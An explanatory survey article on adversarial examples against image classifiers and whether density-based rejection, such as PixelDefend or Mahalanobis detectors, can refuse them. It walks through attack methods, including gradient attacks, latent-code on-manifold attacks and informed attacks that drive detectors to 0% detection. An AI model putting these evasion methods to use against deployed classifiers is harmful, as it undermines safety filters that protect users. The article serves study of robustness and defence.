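# On-manifold adversarial examples and the limits of density-based rejection

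## The idea of refusing inputs that look unfamiliar

Density-based rejection is meant to stop a machine-learning classifier from answering when it is likely to be wrong. A separate model estimates how common similar inputs were in the training data, and the system declines to answer when that estimate falls below a cut-off. The method dates from the 1990s. In the 2010s, researchers proposed it as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen to make a classifier give wrong answers. Whether the defence works depends on where these inputs lie relative to ordinary data and on what the density measures.

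### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. An image input is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each is a list of 3,072 numbers. Each photograph is therefore a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, which the classifier divides into regions, one per label. Training moves the borders until most of the training points fall in the right region, but it does much less to determine the labels in the rest of the space.

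Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image x that a neural network labelled correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change r that made the network assign that label to x + r. For every network and every image they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different images.

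The best-known case is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, altered its colour values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store. The network had labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence, and it labelled the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018). Their method works out whether raising or lowering each colour value increases the classifier's error, then moves every value by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction. This is so effective because the small changes add up across thousands of inputs. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the attack shifts the output by ε·m·n, although no input moves by more than ε.

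Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give the usual formal definition. An attack on an input x with correct label c* is a perturbation δ that meets two conditions:

the most probable label for x + δ is not c*, and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The size ‖δ‖ is usually the largest change to any single value, and a common limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight steps on a colour scale that runs from 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every δ within the limit. Researchers can't search every possible δ, so they run several strong attacks and count the images that the network still classifies correctly, which gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues measured an ordinary network that classified 94.78% of clean images correctly and had a robust accuracy of 0%.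 Hardened networks have higher robust accuracy but are less accurate on clean images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists one that labels 79.1% of untouched photographs correctly, and 53.1% when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 4/255.

Some definitions of an adversarial example require the change to the input to be small, as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) does. Real attackers often make cruder changes. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) give the example of spammers who get explicit pictures past a filter by laying a large coloured rectangle over them. A wider definition includes both kinds, since it counts any input chosen so that the classifier gets it wrong.

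### Classifiers that may refuse

A selective classifier, or classifier with a reject option, can refuse an input instead of labeling it. Chow studied such systems for character recognition in 1957. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to refuse. One is ambiguity, where the classes overlap or the classifier fits the data badly. The other is novelty, where the input differs greatly from everything in the training set.

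Two numbers describe how well refusal works. Write f for the classifier, y for the true label and A for the set of inputs that the system accepts. Let P be the distribution behind the training data, and Q the distribution of the inputs that arrive in use, which an attacker may influence. Then:

error rate on accepted inputs = Pr[ f(x) ≠ y | x ∈ A ], with x from Q

false rejection rate = Pr[ x ∉ A ], with x from P

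The false rejection rate counts only refusals of inputs drawn from P, because refusing an attacker's inputs harms nobody. If every input came from an attacker, it would be correct to refuse them all.

Researchers measure errors in different ways. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), which concerns decision systems built on language models, uses the conditional probability above. Goldwasser and colleagues use the joint probability Pr[ f(x) ≠ y and x ∈ A ]. If a system receives 1,000 inputs, accepts 100 and gets 20 of those wrong, its conditional error rate is 20% and its joint error rate is 2%. A system can reduce the joint rate to zero by refusing every input, so Goldwasser and colleagues bound the sum of the joint rate and the false rejection rate.

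Some trade-off between errors and refusals is unavoidable. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to set it. A designer can cap the error rate and answer as many inputs as possible, or fix the share of inputs to answer and make as few errors as possible. In density-based rejection, the designer first decides how many ordinary inputs the system may turn away.

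A classifier's own confidence, the obvious signal for refusing an input, is a poor one against an attacker, as the image misclassified as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence suggests. In another experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Confidence can also become a less reliable signal when nobody is attacking. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports tests on CIFAR-10 photographs with increasing amounts of corruption, and on cancer-detection data from a hospital system absent from the training set. The further the data drifted from the training data, the worse confidence became at separating easy inputs from hard ones.

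This is the reason to judge an input only by how closely it resembles the training data, without using the classifier. Hendrickx and colleagues call this design a separated rejector. It filters inputs before they reach the classifier, and it can be added to any classifier without retraining. However, it doesn't account for which inputs the classifier tends to get wrong.

### Density, support and the data manifold

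Ordinary inputs are like thousands of dots scattered along a wavy curve on a large sheet of paper. Nearly all the dots lie very close to the curve, and they are denser in some stretches than in others. Locating a dot on the paper takes two numbers, but its distance along the curve is almost enough by itself.

The curve is the data manifold, the low-dimensional set on or near which real data lie. The support is the region where dots can occur at all, in this picture a thin band around the curve. The density at a point is the amount of probability per unit of area there. It is highest where the dots crowd together, drops steeply on either side of the band, and is zero over most of the sheet. (If every dot lay exactly on the curve, the density would be infinite there and zero everywhere else, so anyone who fits a density has to give the band some width.)

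An attacker can move a dot sideways, off the curve of normal data and onto blank paper. If the classifier gets the new point wrong, it is an off-manifold adversarial example. The attacker can also move the dot along the curve to a place where dots are normal but the classifier is wrong. If the true label there is unambiguous, the new point is an on-manifold adversarial example. A density model has a chance of detecting the sideways move.

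Photographs have far more directions that lead off the data manifold than dots on paper do. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the natural images in a CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 20 independent directions, out of 3,072. Their method, which uses distances between nearest neighbours, tends to underestimate the number, but the gap is still very large.

A density must be integrated over a region to give a probability, as Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) explain in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* Unlike a probability, a density can exceed 1. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01, for example, has a density of about 40 at its peak. Researchers usually report densities, or likelihoods, on a logarithmic scale. A common unit is bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of input values, so a lower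 figure means a higher density.

Nobody knows the true density of photographs, so the rule needs a generative model to estimate it, meaning a neural network that learns the distribution of its training data. An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN gives each colour value a probability based on the values before it, and multiplies these probabilities to get the image's likelihood. A variational autoencoder treats an image as the noisy decoding of a short hidden code. It provides a lower bound on the log density, because summing over all possible codes would take too long. A normalizing flow maps the image reversibly to a point in a simple distribution, usually a bell curve in many dimensions, and multiplies the density at that point by a factor for how much the map stretches or squeezes space. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images in many small steps, and combining its errors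 across the noise levels gives a bound on the log density.

### The density rule

The rule usually carries Christopher Bishop's name. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, which appeared in 1994, he asked when the users of a trained network can rely on its outputs in routine service. He singled out novel inputs as a potential source of error and tried out a measure of novelty on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. In the form that later authors trace to him, the rule has three steps:

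1. Fit a density p(x) to the training inputs, ignoring their labels.
2. Choose a false rejection rate, say 5%, and find the threshold λ such that 5% of ordinary inputs have a density of λ or less.
3. Refuse every input with p(x) ≤ λ, and send the rest to the classifier.

Suppose the inputs are single numbers that follow the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is 0.399 at the centre, 0.242 at x = 1 and 0.0044 at x = 3. For a false rejection rate of 5%, the threshold λ is the density at 1.96, about 0.058, because 5% of inputs lie farther than that from the centre. The rule accepts an input of 1 and refuses an input of 3. It also refuses 2.2, where the density is 0.035, although nearly 3% of legitimate inputs lie at least that far from the centre. A designer who wants to refuse fewer legitimate inputs can choose a false rejection rate of 1%, which lowers the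 threshold to 0.014 and moves the cut-off points to 2.58 on either side. The rule then accepts an input of 2.2, even if an attacker placed it there.

Le Lan and Dinh (2021) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that infinitely many other rules would also refuse 5% of ordinary inputs. For example, a rule could refuse only numbers above 1.645, or only those within 0.063 of the centre. The density rule differs by accepting the smallest region that holds 95% of the probability, in this case the 3.92 units between −1.96 and 1.96. This leaves as little unoccupied space as possible inside the accepted region for an attacker to use.

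For images, the threshold comes from ranking densities, since there is no bell-curve table to consult. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) compares the density of a new image with the densities of all N training images. If T of those are no higher, the new image has a p-value of (T + 1)/(N + 1), and refusing images with a p-value below 0.05 applies the 5% rule. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, a new image passes if at least 2,500 of them have a density no higher than its own.

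This procedure doesn't require examples of attacks, which is much of its appeal. Similar rules are still in use. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) screens inputs to models that link images and text by measuring how far a model's internal representation of an image lies from its representations of clean images. One of its scores is a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump on each clean reference point and averages the heights of the bumps at the new point. A threshold on the score then separates clean images from adversarial ones.

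### Four premises

The case for the rule as a defence against adversarial inputs rests on four claims:

1. Adversarial inputs leave the data distribution.
2. A trained generative model gives such inputs low density.
3. Low density is the right meaning of "unfamiliar".
4. If a harmful input looks ordinary, refusal cannot help.

The claim that adversarial inputs fall outside the data distribution is nearly as old as the term "adversarial examples". Szegedy and colleagues described them as low-probability pockets that random sampling around an image would rarely hit. Song and colleagues made the idea a testable hypothesis that adversarial examples lie mostly in low-probability regions of the training distribution and fool classifiers mainly for that reason. Others assume the claim is true. The survey by Hendrickx and colleagues, for example, classifies adversarial examples as novelty.

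Even if adversarial examples do fall in regions without training data, the rejection rule relies on an estimated density, which may be wrong in exactly those regions because the model had no data there to learn from. Whether trained models assign low density to unfamiliar inputs can be tested with any images from outside the training set. Nalisnick and colleagues found models that assign higher likelihood to some of these images than to their own training data.

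Even with a perfect density estimate, rejection would rely on the premise that "unfamiliar" means low density. Many regions hold 95% of the probability, and this premise is the reason for choosing the one where density is highest. It also underlies the hope that one threshold will catch kinds of strange input that nobody foresaw. Le Lan and Dinh dispute the premise on mathematical grounds.

The last premise adds the claim that a density filter does everything refusal can do. On this view, whatever passes the filter looks like ordinary data, so a system that refused it would have to refuse ordinary data too. A density filter could stop many attacks even if this premise were false, but anyone who accepts it will put all their effort into better density estimates and leave the remaining errors to the classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues, by contrast, prove guarantees for refusal that hold however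 ordinary an attacker's inputs look.

Any one of the four can fail while the others hold, so each needs its own test, starting with where adversarial inputs lie.

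## Adversarial inputs that leave the data distribution

Two studies used different measurements and found that the usual adversarial attacks produce images outside the data distribution. Song and colleagues estimated the likelihood of attacked photographs and found it far lower than that of clean ones. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) measured how far attacked images lie from the data manifold. These results don't mean that an attacker has to leave the distribution.

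### The PixelDefend test

Adversarial images made for one network often fool others, which suggests that the images themselves are unusual. Song and colleagues proposed that these images lie where training data are scarce, which would leave every classifier trained on the same data unprepared for them. To test this, they trained a PixelCNN on clean photographs only, with no information about the attacks or the classifier. They then ranked each new image's likelihood among those of the training images and converted the rank into a p-value, which is small when few training images have a likelihood as low.

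If an image comes from the same distribution as the training images, every rank is equally likely, so the p-values of such images should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The p-values of clean CIFAR-10 test images were spread almost evenly, which suggests that the PixelCNN had not simply memorised its training set.

The researchers then perturbed the test images in five ways, changing each colour value by at most 8 of 255 levels, or about 3%. The classifier was a ResNet, a common type of image network, which labelled 92% of clean images correctly. Random noise reduced its accuracy to 87%. The one-step gradient method of Goodfellow and colleagues reduced it to 15%, and an iterated version reduced it to 0%. DeepFool, which estimates the nearest border between labels, reduced it to 6%, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label, reduced it to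 0%.

All five perturbations lowered the likelihood. For random noise and the two gradient methods, the p-values clustered near zero. The p-values for DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner also shifted clearly, but by less, because these attacks make smaller changes.

The PixelCNN is so sensitive to noise because small decreases in likelihood add up over an image's 3,072 values. The average clean test image has 3.0 bits per dimension. With a cut-off of 4.5, the test flags 175 of 10,000 clean images and 9,874 of 10,000 images with random noise. An image at the cut-off has 1.5 more bits per dimension than the average clean image, which makes its likelihood 2^4,608 times smaller, although a person would barely notice the noise.

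The classifier still labelled 87.3% of the noisy images correctly. A filter with this cut-off would reject nearly all of them, including thousands that the classifier would have labelled correctly. The test detects departure from the data, which is a poor predictor of misclassification. Random noise was among the easiest perturbations to detect and reduced accuracy the least, while Carlini–Wagner was among the hardest to detect and caused the classifier to mislabel every image.

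Song and colleagues replied that the classifier's tolerance of noise comes from its design, and that the training data don't guarantee it. They described a second classifier that gives the same labels as the first on images below 4.5 bits per dimension and picks a label at random for all others. Its accuracy would be 90.6% on clean test images, only 1.4 percentage points lower than the original's, but 11.0% on noisy ones. A designer who tests only on clean images would hardly notice the difference. This is a good argument for rejecting any input that lies outside the data distribution, even if the classifier is often right about such inputs.

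The test is also one-sided. The researchers note that a PixelCNN easily detects changes that lower an image's likelihood, but not changes that raise it.

### Measuring the distance to the manifold

A density model may be wrong about regions where it had no data, so measuring an image's distance from the manifold directly is a useful check. The manifold of natural images is unknown, so Stutz and colleagues built a dataset, FONTS, using a known procedure. They randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces to produce 960,000 training images of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values each. Once the letter and typeface are fixed, six numbers determine the image: two for the shift, two for the shear, and one each for scale and rotation. The manifold is the set of all images that this procedure can produce, and a computer can search it for the one closest to any given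 image.

The researchers also used EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, taking 240,000 digits for training and 40,000 for testing. The exact manifold of handwritten digits is unknown, so they approximated it for each adversarial example. They found the example's 50 nearest neighbours in the data, then used the flat surface that passes through the original image and extends towards those neighbours.

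The measurement itself is simple geometry. If a perturbation δ leaves a flat manifold at an angle θ, then

distance to the manifold = ‖δ‖ · sin θ,

where ‖δ‖ is the ordinary straight-line length of δ. A perturbation along the manifold ends at distance zero. One at 45 degrees ends at about 71% of its own length, and one at a right angle ends at its full length.

The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly ten times the limit in the PixelDefend experiment, and it stopped as soon as the label changed. On FONTS, the closest point on the manifold was almost always the original image. The distance to the manifold was therefore about equal to the size of the perturbation, which means the adversarial examples had left the manifold almost at right angles. The EMNIST results were similar, despite the crude approximation. Some background pixels in EMNIST have the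 same value in every digit, so an attack that changes one of them produces an image with zero probability under the data distribution.

This measurement can't serve as a detector because it requires both the attacked image and the original, and a deployed system receives only the attacked image.

### Why leaving is the easy way

The right angles are not very remarkable, because almost any perturbation chosen without regard to the manifold will leave it at nearly a right angle, whether or not it fools the classifier. In a space of n dimensions, a random direction has on average only k/n of its squared length inside a surface of k dimensions. With the six directions of FONTS and its 784 pixel values, a random perturbation would end at a distance from the manifold of about 99.6% of its own length. With the 50 directions in the EMNIST approximation, the figure would be about 97%. This is also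 why the PixelCNN assigned such low likelihood to random noise.

The same count shows why leaving the manifold is an efficient way to fool a network. Let g be the classifier's gradient, the direction in which its error grows fastest. A short step of length r along g raises the error by about r·‖g‖. An attacker who has to stay on the manifold can use only the part of g that runs along it. If the classifier is about equally sensitive in every direction, that part has a typical length of ‖g‖·√(k/n). Salvatore and colleagues estimated that k is about 20 for a CIFAR-10 class, where n is 3,072, so the factor √(k/n) is about 0.08. The attacker would therefore need a step about twelve times as long to raise the error by the same amount.

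Training makes the difference larger, because it steadies the classifier's answer mainly along the manifold. Stutz and colleagues turned this idea into a short proof. Let L(x) be the classifier's expected error at x, measured by its training loss, and suppose that L is constant on the manifold around x because training has brought it close to zero there. For any nearby point x′ on the manifold, the mean value theorem gives

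0 = L(x′) − L(x) = ∇L(z) · (x′ − x)

for some point z between the two. As x′ moves towards x, so does z, and x′ − x turns into a direction along the manifold. The gradient ∇L(x) is therefore at right angles to every direction along the manifold. An attack that follows the gradient will step straight off it.

The proof depends on L being constant on the manifold around x. If the error is low everywhere there, the classifier makes no mistakes, and an attacker has no on-manifold adversarial example to find. If the classifier makes mistakes on realistic images near x, L is not constant, and the gradient can point partly along the manifold. The proof therefore describes a classifier that has learned its data almost perfectly near x. It doesn't show that classifiers reach this state everywhere, and Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold adversarial examples, though with more difficulty.

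The evidence supports the claim that adversarial inputs usually leave the data distribution, but not the claim that they must. In both sets of experiments, the attacks aimed only to cause an error within a size limit, and they used whatever perturbation did so most easily. Their objective did not reward staying close to the data, whereas an attacker who faces a density filter has a reason to do so.

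### Detection when the attacker is unaware

If ordinary attacks move inputs off the data distribution, a detector of unfamiliar inputs should catch them, at least when the attacker doesn't know about the detector. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 such detectors, all of which work on top of an already trained classifier. Among other measures, they reported the AUC, which is the probability that a detector rates a random adversarial image as stranger than a random clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

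On ImageNet, 12 of the 16 detectors had an AUC below 0.06 against a standard iterated gradient attack on a ResNet, meaning they almost always rated the adversarial images as more familiar than the clean ones. Many of these detectors rely on the classifier's outputs, so an attack that makes the classifier confident in a wrong label also makes the input score as normal.

The exceptions were two detectors that use the Mahalanobis distance, with AUCs of 0.9995 and 0.95. This is the distance between an input's internal representation in the network and the average for a class, scaled by how widely clean data spread in each direction. Setting a cut-off on this distance is a form of the density rule, because it is equivalent to fitting a bell curve to each class and rejecting inputs of low density. This method was also unreliable, as the better of the two detectors had an AUC of only 0.53 against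 the one-step gradient attack on the same network.

Results for this type of detector also vary between studies. On CIFAR-10 with a small ResNet, Lorenz and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.84 against the iterated attack. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) used the same dataset and type of network, but his detector flagged 98% of adversarial images at a false rejection rate of 5%, which a detector with an AUC of 0.84 could not do. Details such as attack strength or the choice of network layer evidently matter a lot, so a single high detection rate is weak evidence that a detector works in general.

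### Detection when the attacker is informed

Most detectors that work well against attackers unaware of them fail against attackers who know about them. This is consistent with Florian Tramèr's proof that detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly.

PixelDefend is an early example. The full system also repaired images before classifying them, by moving each colour value up to 16 levels towards the most probable value under the PixelCNN. Song and colleagues reported that combining repair with a hardened network raised accuracy under the strongest attack on CIFAR-10 from 32% to 70%. They thought attacks on the combined system would be hard to find, partly because their own attempts had failed. The gradient vanished over the long chain of computations, and ten hours of computing on 100 images produced no successful attacks.

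A failed search of this kind proves little. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) point out in *Learning to Verify* that a defence can look robust merely because the attack can't optimise through it. PixelDefend's accuracy figures did not hold up, and Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) list PixelDefend in *Provable Adversarial Detection* among the methods that informed attackers routinely bypass.

In a recent study, Borji altered images so heavily that people could no longer recognise them, while the network kept its original, correct label. The Mahalanobis detector flagged 100% of these images when the attacker did not know about it and 0% when the attacker did. The informed attack also reduced the detection rate of a second detector, fitted to separate data, to 0%, so the attacker did not need to know the detector's exact settings. In a pilot, five volunteers recognised about 9% of such images at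 the size of change used for the informed attack.

The altered images that passed the detector were still as far from the originals as before, so the attacker had moved them to where the detector's estimate was wrong, not back to the data distribution. An input that an informed attacker gets past the detector may therefore still lie outside the data. In such a case, the first premise can be true while the second, that a trained model gives such inputs low density, is false.

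Some developers of recent detectors have tested them against informed attackers and others have not:

| Detector | Tested against informed attackers? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Razmjoo and colleagues, December 2025 | No | Caught 92.7% to 100% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack |
| Mahalanobis detector, Borji, July 2026 | Yes | Fell from 100% to 0% on unrecognisable images |
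| Kaul and colleagues, October 2026 | Yes, but the attacker lacked a secret key | Accuracy of about 97% against most unaware attacks, 84% to 90% against informed ones |
| Vashagh and Razavi-Far, November 2026 | Yes | 57% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images got past, or 96% with another type of perturbation |

The first row refers to *GradID* (Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki, 2025), which counts the independent directions in which a network's gradients vary. Its detection rates are high, but the detector accepts only values between the 10th and 90th percentiles of clean images, so it should also refuse about 20% of clean images. The calculation also uses the tested image's correct label, which a deployed system would not know.

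Kaul and colleagues compare an image's neighbours in the network's internal representation with its neighbours after a second transformation, which rounds each pixel value to a prime number. Secret bits decide whether each value is rounded up or down. The informed attackers in their test knew the design but not the bits, so the result depends on keeping the bits secret.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far train a second network to check the first one's answers, using attacks aimed at both. These attacks limited the change to any single colour value. When the limit was instead on the overall length of the perturbation, nearly all adversarial images got past the second network on CIFAR-10, but only 38% did on STL-10, another set of photographs. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors from one network to another, also includes informed attackers in its final evaluation.

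*Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (Chen, Ji and Guo, 2026), however, reports a detector that reached an AUC of 1.0 against attackers unaware of it. The paper studies a robot's world model, a network that predicts what will happen next from a camera image. The attack alters the image slightly to spoil the prediction, and the detector measures how large a correction the model's own denoiser makes to the predicted frames.

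Chen and colleagues then let the attacker put more and more weight on evading the detector. As the detector's AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.88, 0.31 and finally 0.06, the corruption of the prediction (where 0 means no change) fell from 0.279 to 0.241, 0.156 and 0.064. They conclude that an attacker can't evade the detector without giving up the corruption, but their results show a less complete trade-off. At an AUC of 0.31, the detector usually rated corrupted predictions as more normal than clean ones, yet 56% of the original corruption remained. The test covered only four tasks.

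Still, evading detection limited the harm here, because the attacker wanted the prediction to differ as much as possible from the normal one, and large differences tended to be unnatural by the denoiser's measure. By contrast, an attack on a classifier succeeds as soon as the label is wrong, however small the departure from the data.

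## Adversarial inputs that stay on the data distribution

A classifier that gets some ordinary test images wrong has errors on the data distribution, and an attacker can search for them. Stutz and colleagues found such errors on all four datasets they tested, although they were harder to find than the usual adversarial examples. These inputs can be as typical as any other, so even a perfect density model may accept them.

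### What counts as on-manifold

Let x be an image with label y, f the classifier, and p the true distribution of images and labels. Stutz and colleagues define an on-manifold adversarial example for x as a changed image x̃ for which

f(x̃) ≠ y, and p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′.

An altered image that stays on the data distribution is an adversarial example if the classifier mislabels it and the original label is still the most probable one. Suppose an attacker alters a handwritten 5 until the classifier reads it as a 6. If 90% of the digits that look like the altered image are fives, the classifier is wrong and the image is an adversarial example. If 70% of them are sixes, the attacker has turned the 5 into a 6, and the classifier is right. Stutz and colleagues used this distinction to dispute an earlier proof that accuracy and robustness conflict, because the attacker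 in that proof may change the true label.

Off-manifold inputs are also excluded. Among real examples that look like x̃, p(y | x̃) is the fraction with label y, and an image that never occurs in the data has no such examples. The data distribution therefore doesn't define a label for a noisy panda, even though people would still call it a panda.

Taken literally, the definition includes an image with a 51% probability of being a 5. Misclassifying that image wouldn't show a flaw in the classifier, so it makes sense to require a clear label too.

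An ordinary test error with a clear label differs from an on-manifold adversarial example only in how people find it. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) calls misclassified natural images "natural adversarial samples" and notes that they are more commonly called test-time errors. A tester draws images at random and counts the mistakes, while an attacker needs to find only one. A classifier that gets one image in a thousand wrong will do well on the test, but an attacker with time to search can still find an error.

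### When the true class changes and the prediction does not

The definition misses images altered so that the true class changes but the classifier's answer stays the same. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) made such images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. To alter an 8, for example, they found the closest training image of a different digit, such as a 3, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. They then copied over just enough of the differing pixels to turn the 8 into a 3. This changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. Where several versions were possible, they used a generative model to pick the one most likely to belong to the new class.

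Forty people judged the altered images and gave 55 of the 100 a new label. On those 55, an ordinary network matched their labels 54% of the time. A network hardened against changes to a few pixels matched them 38% of the time, although another hardened model reached 58%. A simpler version of the attack kept every pixel change within 0.3, the limit that Stutz and colleagues set for ordinary attacks. It changed the label people gave in 21 of 100 cases, and five of the six models tested got all 21 wrong. Limiting the size of a change therefore does not guarantee that the true label stays the same, even for simple digits.

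The altered 8 isn't an adversarial example by the definition above, because the classifier still outputs "8", the label of the original. But the image now shows a 3, and the same pixels would qualify if the attacker had started from a genuine 3. A deployed system has no access to the starting image, so it can't make this distinction, nor does it need to. The relevant set for refusal is the error set E, which contains every input the classifier gets wrong, regardless of origin. The share of ordinary inputs that fall in E is μ(E).

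### Searching through a generative model

Changing pixels directly almost always leads off the manifold. Stutz and colleagues therefore changed the short code from which a generative model draws the image. For each class they trained a variational autoencoder together with a second network that tries to tell its output from real images, which pushes the autoencoder towards sharper pictures. The attack then runs as follows:

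1. The encoder for the image's class turns the image x into a code z of ten numbers.
2. The attacker adds a small change ζ to the code, and the decoder draws the image dec(z + ζ).
3. The classifier labels this image. The attacker works out how each number in the code affects the classifier's error, and adjusts ζ to raise it.
4. The attacker repeats this up to 40 times, stopping as soon as the label is wrong.

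In symbols, the attacker maximises the training loss

L( f(dec(z + ζ)), y ), with no entry of ζ larger than 0.3.

The numbers in the code also had to stay between −2 and 2, the range that holds about 95% of a standard bell curve.

Training one decoder per class is meant to keep the label fixed, since a decoder trained only on fives should generate only fives. This is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee the label. Some people write fives that look like sixes, and a good decoder for fives can generate those too. The decoder ensures only that the image is possible given the label, not that the label is the most probable one given the image, as the definition requires.

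The results depended on how well the researchers could model each manifold:

| Dataset | Content | Manifold | Typical on-manifold change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FONTS | Printed letters A to J | Known exactly | The letter shifts, tilts, turns or changes size |
| EMNIST | Handwritten digits | Learned | An 8 loses its tail |
| Fashion-MNIST | Small pictures of clothing | Learned | A pullover loses its collar |
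| CelebA | Faces, labelled male or female | Learned, with difficulty | Mostly unrealistic faces |

These changes make sense to a person, unlike the noise patterns of ordinary attacks, although they usually alter the pixels more.

### Are they simply generalization errors?

Stutz and colleagues argue that robustness to on-manifold attacks is essentially generalization, the ability to classify new data correctly. An on-manifold adversarial example could have appeared in the test set, so a classifier that gets it wrong has failed to generalize.

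They tested this by training five classifiers at each of several training-set sizes, from 250 to 40,000 images, and attacking them all. As more training data lowered the test error, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often. The relationship was clear on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST. The success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed with test error, unless the classifier had been trained on adversarial examples.

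If the claim is right, training on on-manifold adversarial examples should also improve accuracy on ordinary images. It did on FONTS, by a wide margin when training data were scarce. The gain was smaller on EMNIST and disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, where the decoder matched the data less well. Replacing the decoder with worst-case shifts, rotations, shears and changes of scale restored the benefit.

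So far this supports the claim, but "the same thing" is too strong if it means the two rates are equal. A test image is an error only if it lies in E, while an attack succeeds if any point of E is within reach of the image, which can be true of far more images.

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, studied a case simple enough to compute this gap. The true label depends on which side of a flat boundary the input lies, and the classifier has learned a slightly tilted boundary. Let w be the direction at right angles to the true boundary, and ŵ the direction that the classifier learned. The attacker may only move at right angles to w, which keeps the input at exactly the same distance from the true boundary. With a limit ε on the length of the move, the attacker can change the classifier's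 answer when

ε · ‖ŵ⊥‖ ≥ |ŵ · x|,

where ŵ⊥ is the part of ŵ at right angles to w. If the classifier has learned the exact direction, ŵ⊥ is zero and no such attack exists. It then makes no test errors either, provided that the labels contain no noise. The same tilt causes both kinds of failure, just as the claim would have it. More training data reduces the tilt but, under the assumptions of the paper, never removes it.

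The two failure rates can still be very different. Suppose inputs are spread evenly in all directions and the classifier's boundary is tilted 1.8 degrees from the true one, which gives a test error of 1%. If an attacker may move an input by a tenth of its typical length, the formula of Vilucchio and colleagues implies that the attacker can change the answer on about 1% of inputs in 20 dimensions and about 14% in 3,072 dimensions. So although on-manifold adversarial examples are generalization errors, many images can have one nearby even when test error is low.

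The weak point in the experiments is the decoder, which only approximates the manifold. An image it generates may lie slightly off the real manifold, and the classifier may then be wrong for the same reason that it is wrong about adversarial noise. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that some of their examples, such as a misshapen A, are not strictly on the true manifold. They also attribute the weaker relationship on Fashion-MNIST to images that were too far from real generalization errors. This objection doesn't apply to FONTS, whose manifold is known exactly, so FONTS is the best evidence in the study even though its letters are artificial. On-manifold errors exist regardless of the decoder, because every clearly labelled photograph that a classifier gets wrong in an ordinary test is one.

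### Hardened networks and the directions they neglect

The usual way to harden a network is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to what the network learns from. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested whether this also protects against on-manifold attacks. They used two kinds of attack. The ordinary kind changes an image's pixels within a limit, and the other changes the code that a generative model turns into an image of a given class. They ran the tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives the share of images that each network still classified correctly.

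| Dataset and network | No attack | Pixel attack | Attack through a generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.8% | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| MNIST, hardened | 98.7% | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, hardened | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet, hardened | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |

Networks hardened against pixel changes had little protection against attacks through a generator, and vice versa. A CIFAR-10 network trained on generated adversarial examples classified 26.7% of images correctly under the generator attack, but only 3.2% under the pixel attack. Training on both kinds of example raised these figures to 28.5% and 49.8%.

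Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks are more powerful than pixel attacks. Their results support this for hardened networks. For ordinary networks, the two were about equally damaging, and on MNIST the pixel attack did more damage. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because the generator attack had a limit on changes to the code but none on changes to the pixels, so it could alter an image much more. The decoder problem applies here too.

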